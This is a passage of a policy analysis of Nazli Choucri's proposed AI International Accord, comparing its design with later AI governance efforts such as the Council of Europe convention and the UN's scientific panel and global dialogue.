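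At the April event, Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, advised the drafters to make the accord more specific by finding technical rules that any government would want, democratic or not, and making them binding. He gave the examples of requiring AI systems to do what they are supposed to do and banning the development of AI for criminal purposes. The first rule would be hard to obey because developers cannot yet guarantee how their systems will behave. The ban on criminal AI looks achievable, since criminals attack every country.

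To carry out the accord, Choucri proposes a "support system" with these main parts:

- a code of ethics for people who develop or use AI
- systems to monitor how AI performs in the hands of governments, companies and individuals
- certification of AI assistants
- a scientific committee to review new developments and issue directives for safe use
- the World Alliance for Digital Governance, to enforce the accord

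Choucri does not say whether the committee's "directives" would be binding or advisory, and its power depends on which she means. The committee would be a world regulator if they were binding, but would otherwise resemble the UN's panel of climate scientists.

She also expects the UN to support some of the Forum's own projects, including a "Global Enlightenment Prize" and AIWS City. The Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum's *Policy Lab Fundamental Rights in AI & Digital Societies* (2021) names NovaWorld, a property project in Vietnam, as the developer of AIWS City and thanks it for supporting their conference. Diplomats would almost certainly remove these clauses, which have no place in a treaty on AI.

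### The case for acting early

Choucri argued for moving quickly because, she said, the dividing lines over AI were still fluid. She made this claim at the Boston Global Forum's first panel on the accord (*World Leaders and Distinguished Thinkers at the first AI International Accord Panel*, 2021). This is a good reason to negotiate early, because a government can more easily accept a fair rule when it does not know whether the rule will help or hurt it.

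But some divisions already existed. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to several Chinese AI companies over surveillance in Xinjiang. In a December 2020 speech to the Boston Global Forum, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, contrasted Europe's values with "competitors like China", and Lambrinidis spoke of rival systems of digital governance. The Forum's own accord initiative also set democracies apart. *Annoucement of the Artificial Intelligence International Accord Initiative* (2021), which launched it in January 2021, still listed a Democratic Alliance as one of its three goals.

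Choucri names two possible precedents, nuclear power and climate change, and does not choose between them. Nuclear agreements depend on material that inspectors can count. Few states can enrich uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks where declared material goes. Climate agreements cover nearly every country and a huge number of activities. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target, reports its progress, and faces no penalty for missing the target.

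The accord's warnings fit the nuclear precedent, because if people could lose control of AI entirely, governments cannot wait decades for evidence to build up. But its design is much closer to that of the climate agreements, with broad participation, national implementation and scientific review. This resemblance is not surprising, since Choucri has also edited a book series on global environmental accords.

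AI probably needs both inspection and national reporting. Governments could track the largest collections of advanced chips somewhat as inspectors track uranium, which would cover the training of the most powerful models. Everyday uses are too numerous to inspect, so national reporting suits them better, though AI has no common unit of harm comparable to the tonne of carbon dioxide in climate policy.

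Choucri briefly mentions a more modest precedent, the long record of international agreement on standards and certification. In aviation, for example, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates under the Chicago Convention of 1944 if the certificates meet minimum international standards. A similar rule for AI assistants would give their certification some force in other countries.

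### Inconsistencies in the draft

Choucri says there are five basic principles but lists four. This is probably a slip, because nothing later in the chapter depends on a fifth, though Choucri repeated it in a later set of selections from the chapter. The Boston Global Forum corrected the number to four when it adapted the passage for its *Shared Framework for Global Governance AI Assistants and ChatGPT* (2023).

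Choucri's position on enforcement is a more serious problem. She praises a tradition of social order that rests on consensus instead of force or formal regulation, yet she wants the World Alliance to be "the global authority to enforce the emergent accord". The best reply is that consensus and enforcement belong to different stages. States can agree to rules freely and then accept enforcement, as they do when they join the World Trade Organization, and Choucri calls consensus a "precursor".

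That reply leaves a contradiction over penalties unresolved. Choucri expects businesses to accept penalties for non-compliance and to support sanctions, but in the closing note she writes that punishments "do not work". She argues that many technology companies are larger than most countries, and so asks, "Whom to punish?" She could avoid the contradiction by relying on exclusion instead. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, gave governments a reason to join by restricting trade with non-members in the chemicals it covers. The Social Contract's trade incentive would have worked similarly, but Choucri left it out of the accord. Raghavan wanted the drafters, if they kept sanctions, to define what would trigger them and how they would end.

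It is also unclear who may inspect or punish. Choucri leaves all implementation to "national authorities", so a government that misuses AI would be in charge of investigating itself. Raghavan defended national discretion as wise, because even democracies balance rights and security differently. Choucri could also reply that a framework does not need to settle such details. In December 2021 she suggested that an international team negotiate the actual accord or treaty, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Professor Nazli Choucri speaks about the Declaration of Action* (2022).

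A framework can still specify its institutions. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, suggests a council for political decisions, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a mechanism to settle disputes. The Forum's side made a weaker proposal. In *Calling for a Monitoring System to supervise abuses and violations by Governments*, the Michael Dukakis Institute objects that existing monitors such as Freedom House lack formal authority, then offers to do the monitoring itself, although it has no formal authority either.

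With stricter terms, the accord might lose some of its members or much of its reach. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, exempts most private-sector activity. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects this exemption to limit the convention's effectiveness.

### An example

Suppose a company in country A releases a free AI assistant that answers health questions. People in country B, which has also signed the accord, use it in a language the company barely tested. The assistant gives wrong doses for common medicines, and several hundred people fall ill.

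The company should have taken precautions before the release, but the accord sets no standard for how much testing is enough. The assistant would have needed certification, but Choucri does not say who grants it, whether it must come before release, or whether B has to accept a certificate from A. The company would also have had to allow independent audits, but only of transparency, fairness, accountability and cybersecurity, not medical safety. The scientific committee could have issued directives on health advice if its members had foreseen the problem.

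After the harm, the patients could appeal to their right to avoid "digital damages", a term that Choucri does not define. The accord gives them no right to compensation, but the Social Contract promises "remediation for injustice", so their lawyers might argue that A accepted this duty when it recognised the contract.

If an AI company in country A harmed patients in country B, B's regulator could investigate, but the company's staff and records would be in A. Choucri calls for "response-systems" for violations but does not require A to hand over evidence or collect a fine on B's behalf. The World Alliance could try to overrule A, but that would conflict with the accord's respect for national authority. Choucri also asks the UN to convene willing parties to create international courts for AI, but patients harmed before those courts exist could not use them.

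B would have to rely on its own law and A's goodwill, much as it would without the accord. Choucri could fill part of the gap by borrowing from her own model, the Budapest Convention, which has rules on jurisdiction and requires each country to keep a 24-hour contact point for requests from abroad. A similar duty for AI regulators would at least get B an answer. But if the company had published the AI model's weights, neither government could recall the copies.

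### Which future does the accord aim at?

Choucri does not place the accord on her 2012 grid of futures. It fits best under the "cyber grand bargain", because governments would negotiate it and national authorities would apply it. It also partly resembles the "global cyber commons", since companies and civil society would help write the rules and monitor compliance.

The accord's effect could depend on who joins. If only democracies joined, China and other states outside the accord would go on building AI under their own rules, and each side would have reason to treat the other's systems as a threat, which would be closer to the garrison state than to a grand bargain.

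## What has come of the accord since 2021?

The accord has not become a treaty. The Boston Global Forum built a network around it, reused its text in a framework for chatbots, and has since moved on to a scheme for scoring trust. Meanwhile, governments negotiated a separate AI convention and set up two UN bodies, which cover some of what Choucri asked for.

### The alliance and the plan for a treaty

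The Forum and the Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers, set up the Global Alliance for Digital Governance at a conference on 7–9 September 2021. Choucri had wanted a World Alliance for Digital Governance to enforce the accord, but the new body has little in common with that proposal beyond a similar name. The Boston Global Forum's *Global Law and Accord on Artificial Intelligence and Digital* describes the alliance as "not an organization" but a network, which the Forum and AI World Society coordinate. Governments, companies, "influencers" and artists can take part. To enforce the accord, a body would need members who had accepted its authority and some way to penalise them, whereas the alliance's stated tasks are to coordinate resources and conferences and to protect the values of the Social Contract and the accord.

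The Forum also condensed the accord into a guiding text for the alliance, losing some of its meaning. Under "Precaution", for example, the text calls for a balance of power among governments, businesses, civil society, individuals and AI assistants, which has nothing to do with uncertainty about harm.

According to the Boston Global Forum, Choucri said at a symposium on 12 December 2021 that the planned declaration of action needed a more tangible goal, such as nominating a team to negotiate a treaty. She suggested that the planners settle the main open questions before bringing in lawyers, and that they concentrate on a few developed and developing countries, which could take over the political promotion if they were "really convinced".

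This route has worked before. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister invited other governments to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines by the end of 1997, and 122 did, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But Canada's government led that effort, and Choucri did not name a government that might lead a similar one for AI.

She also suggested using the UN's Summit of the Future, then planned for 2023, to get a decision to work towards an accord, or at least towards some global system for governing AI. At the summit, held in September 2024, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. This went some way towards her weaker aim of a global system, but governments did not start treaty talks. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) explain in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the dialogue has a "non-negotiating format".

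### From a treaty to trust scores

After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the Boston Global Forum adapted Choucri's 2021 work for the opening section of a framework for governing ChatGPT and other AI assistants, which it published on 30 April 2023. Some of the new material is more specific than the accord. After three months of discussions with experts and politicians, the Forum called for clear definitions of liability and jurisdiction, which the accord lacks, and for a record that links an AI system's output to its sources. The Forum lists these as themes, with a line or two on each.

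Choucri writes that nobody can be "left out", but the Forum's action plan starts with an alliance of democracies. The plan describes talks with the United States as already under way and schedules talks with Japan for May and June, the European Union for July and India for September. The Forum also wanted Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft to be represented by September 2023. These were the Forum's own intentions, and they don't show that the governments or companies had committed to taking part.

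By March 2026 the Boston Global Forum was proposing a rating system. Its *AIWS Trust Architecture for the AI Age* (2026) would score individual AI systems from 0 to 100 and create separate indexes for institutions and countries. Year-on-year improvement would make up 15 per cent of an institution's score, and the trustworthiness of civic information would make up 20 per cent of a country's. The national index would affect whether a country could join a "Trusted Order" and have its "Trust Passport" recognised abroad.

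A board of 17 would write and revise the standards. Choucri leads on the international dimension, including cyber governance, and Nemitz and Lagumdzija are also members. Major changes need 12 votes. The Forum has no vote as an institution, but Nguyen, its chief executive, chairs the board and can break ties. His co-founders, Dukakis and Patterson, also have seats. The board would appoint three outside auditors, who could make binding recommendations about its procedures but not about the content of the standards.

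A government that ratifies a treaty owes duties to the other parties and often has to change its own law to meet them, but a score creates no such duties. The Forum calls its approach "voluntary enforcement" and lists its layers as incentives, transparency, consequences and mutual accountability, but a low score does harm only if someone with money or power acts on it.

That can happen without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks treat business from those countries with more suspicion. But governments run the task force and supervise the banks. The Forum would first have to persuade governments, insurers or large buyers to rely on its scores. It also weakens its own case by arguing that voluntary declarations are no longer enough.

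One advantage of scores is that the board can revise them fairly quickly. A working group would take eight weeks to review a proposed change, and public comment would take another six. A new method for scoring AI systems would then take effect at least six months after the board approved it. The whole process would take nine months or more, which is longer than it takes for new models to be released but shorter than most treaty amendments take. This fits Choucri's view that rules should change more slowly than technology without falling far behind.

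The Forum planned to start the next stage, the "Beacon Process", at Harvard on 1 May 2026 and then develop pilot projects. It published all of these documents itself, so they reliably show what it proposed but are poor evidence that anyone else accepted it.

### What governments built

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, began work on an AI treaty in 2019 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026.

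The convention is therefore not in force. According to the Council of Europe, it takes effect at least three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's member states. Four more parties still have to ratify, and three of them must be member states because the EU is not one. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

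On paper, the Council of Europe's convention (2024) fills several gaps in the accord. Choucri asked for precaution without saying what a developer must do before releasing a system. Under the convention, governments must require testing "where appropriate" before first use and after significant changes. They must also consider banning or suspending uses incompatible with human rights, and must give people a way to complain and enough information to contest a decision. These remedies cover only human rights violations. In the earlier example, the patients harmed by a faulty health assistant would have to show that the wrong doses violated their rights as well as injuring them.

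The rules for companies are looser, but each party must still address the risks from private AI, either by applying the convention's principles directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles, the EU through its own AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. The weakness that Hoxtell criticised therefore depends on what each government declares, and the only party to have ratified so far has chosen the stricter option.

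The other exemptions are harder to get round. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research and development before release. If a company lost control of a model during training, the convention might not apply, although Choucri's accord responded to fears of that kind.

The convention's enforcement is weak too. Governments report on their progress within two years of joining, and a conference of the parties can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably. When Britain signed, Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported criticism that the convention lacked enforcement mechanisms and created loopholes.

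The UN's bodies have wider membership but less legal force. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the closest match to Choucri's scientific committee. In July 2026 the panel published a preliminary report, which presented evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. The panel can advise governments but cannot issue the "directives" that Choucri wanted from her committee.

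The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Like the accord, it brings in companies, scientists and civil society alongside governments. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership makes the process legitimate but also makes it difficult to agree on anything beyond the minimum that every member will accept. The dialogue is also short of money because the UN gave it no new regular funding. At the second meeting, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, the new co-chairs will try to reach common understandings on priorities.

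| What the accord asked for | Nearest counterpart in late 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific committee | UN scientific panel | Gives advice, not directives |
| Participation by governments, companies and civil society | UN Global Dialogue | Does not negotiate |
| Code of ethics for developers and users | UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics | Not binding, and mainly for governments |
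| Response to violations of rights | Complaints and remedies under the Council of Europe convention | Not in force, and limited to human rights |
| Certification of AI assistants | No worldwide scheme | EU law provides for checks on high-risk systems, but not on assistants as such |
| World Alliance to enforce the accord | None | |
| International courts for AI | None | |

Most of the missing parts would let an outsider judge or punish a state. They may still come. Governments set up the UN's climate panel in 1988 but did not agree on binding emissions targets until 1997.

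### Did the accord influence any of this?

The resemblances are weak evidence of influence, because the main ideas were already in circulation. The Council of Europe started its work before the Social Contract was written, and Canada and France announced plans for an international panel on AI in December 2018. Camelli and de Mooij trace the two UN bodies to the Secretary-General's 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, to an advisory body he convened in 2023, and to the agreement at the 2024 summit. Choucri's accord is not in that sequence.

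Rotenberg, who signed the Social Contract, is the best-documented link. In July 2020 the Michael Dukakis Institute (2020) announced that he would join it to launch the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The centre soon assessed countries' AI policies in an "AI Social Contract Index", and Rotenberg was still co-editing its report on AI and democratic values in 2025. The centre also knew about the accord, since the Michael Dukakis Institute's *CAIDP 2020 The Year in Review* mentions Choucri's proposal next to von der Leyen's call for a transatlantic AI agreement.

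The centre then took part in both relevant processes. By its own account in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), it sent the UN's advisory body a five-point plan that included an international panel on AI, and the plan informed the body's recommendations.

CAIDP contributed to the Council of Europe talks for over two years, then protested in January 2023 when the negotiators excluded civil society groups from the drafting group. Its long chronology of the talks, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), does not mention the accord. Someone who signed the Social Contract therefore worked on later agreements, but that does not show that Choucri's text shaped them.

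### Does agreement have to wait for a crisis?

Choucri argued for an agreement before states' positions hardened. Five years later, the United States and China, the two most powerful states in AI, are far from any such agreement. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. They write that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training.

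The United States has shown little interest in regulating AI at home either. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to shield the industry from hard regulation. President Donald Trump has also tried to stop US states from regulating AI. China is more willing to create institutions, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But supporting a new organisation is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory. The accord would partly avoid the need for foreign inspections by leaving implementation to national authorities, but then neither country could check whether the other was complying.

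Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may be possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. A crisis forces governments to decide quickly, weakens those who would block a deal and makes cooperation look like a solution. Their examples include the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter international rules for banks, and the Chernobyl nuclear disaster.

The response to Chernobyl also supports Choucri. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, on reporting nuclear accidents and on helping each other respond. They moved that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects. Wilkinson and colleagues accept the general point and want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties with agreed red lines, give AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis,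 and set up back-channels between rivals.

Governments have also sometimes acted in advance, as when the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had put one there. But neither superpower gave up much by signing it, while the United States and China both expect large gains from AI. The treaty shows that foresight can be enough when countries give up little, but Choucri's argument requires it to be enough even when they give up a lot.

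A crisis could also make agreement harder. After COVID-19 broke out, governments took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement, and the United States had withdrawn from the talks by then. After an AI crisis, governments might not even agree on what had happened. If an AI system went out of control and attacked a foreign power grid, the attack could look deliberate, which is the attribution problem from Choucri's cyber theory.

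The best reason not to wait for political support is that some disasters leave no chance to learn from them. Governments survived Chernobyl and could negotiate afterwards, but nobody can count on that if Choucri's "total loss of human control" is a real possibility. Waiting is less dangerous for smaller failures, such as a market crash caused by trading systems, though people would still suffer harm that earlier rules might have prevented.

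Governments could not adopt the accord as it stands, because it has no red lines, no definition of an emergency and no duty to warn other countries. The Council of Europe convention is closer to a usable treaty, but its exemptions would exclude many military accidents and failures during research. A short agreement on emergencies might work better. It could set a deadline for reporting a loss of control and establish 24-hour contact points like those of the Budapest Convention.

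Even the Chatham House group, which argues for preparing, has not ruled out trying to reach agreement now. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, and considers American and Chinese support essential. As president, Britain can put the subject on the agenda but cannot make either country agree.
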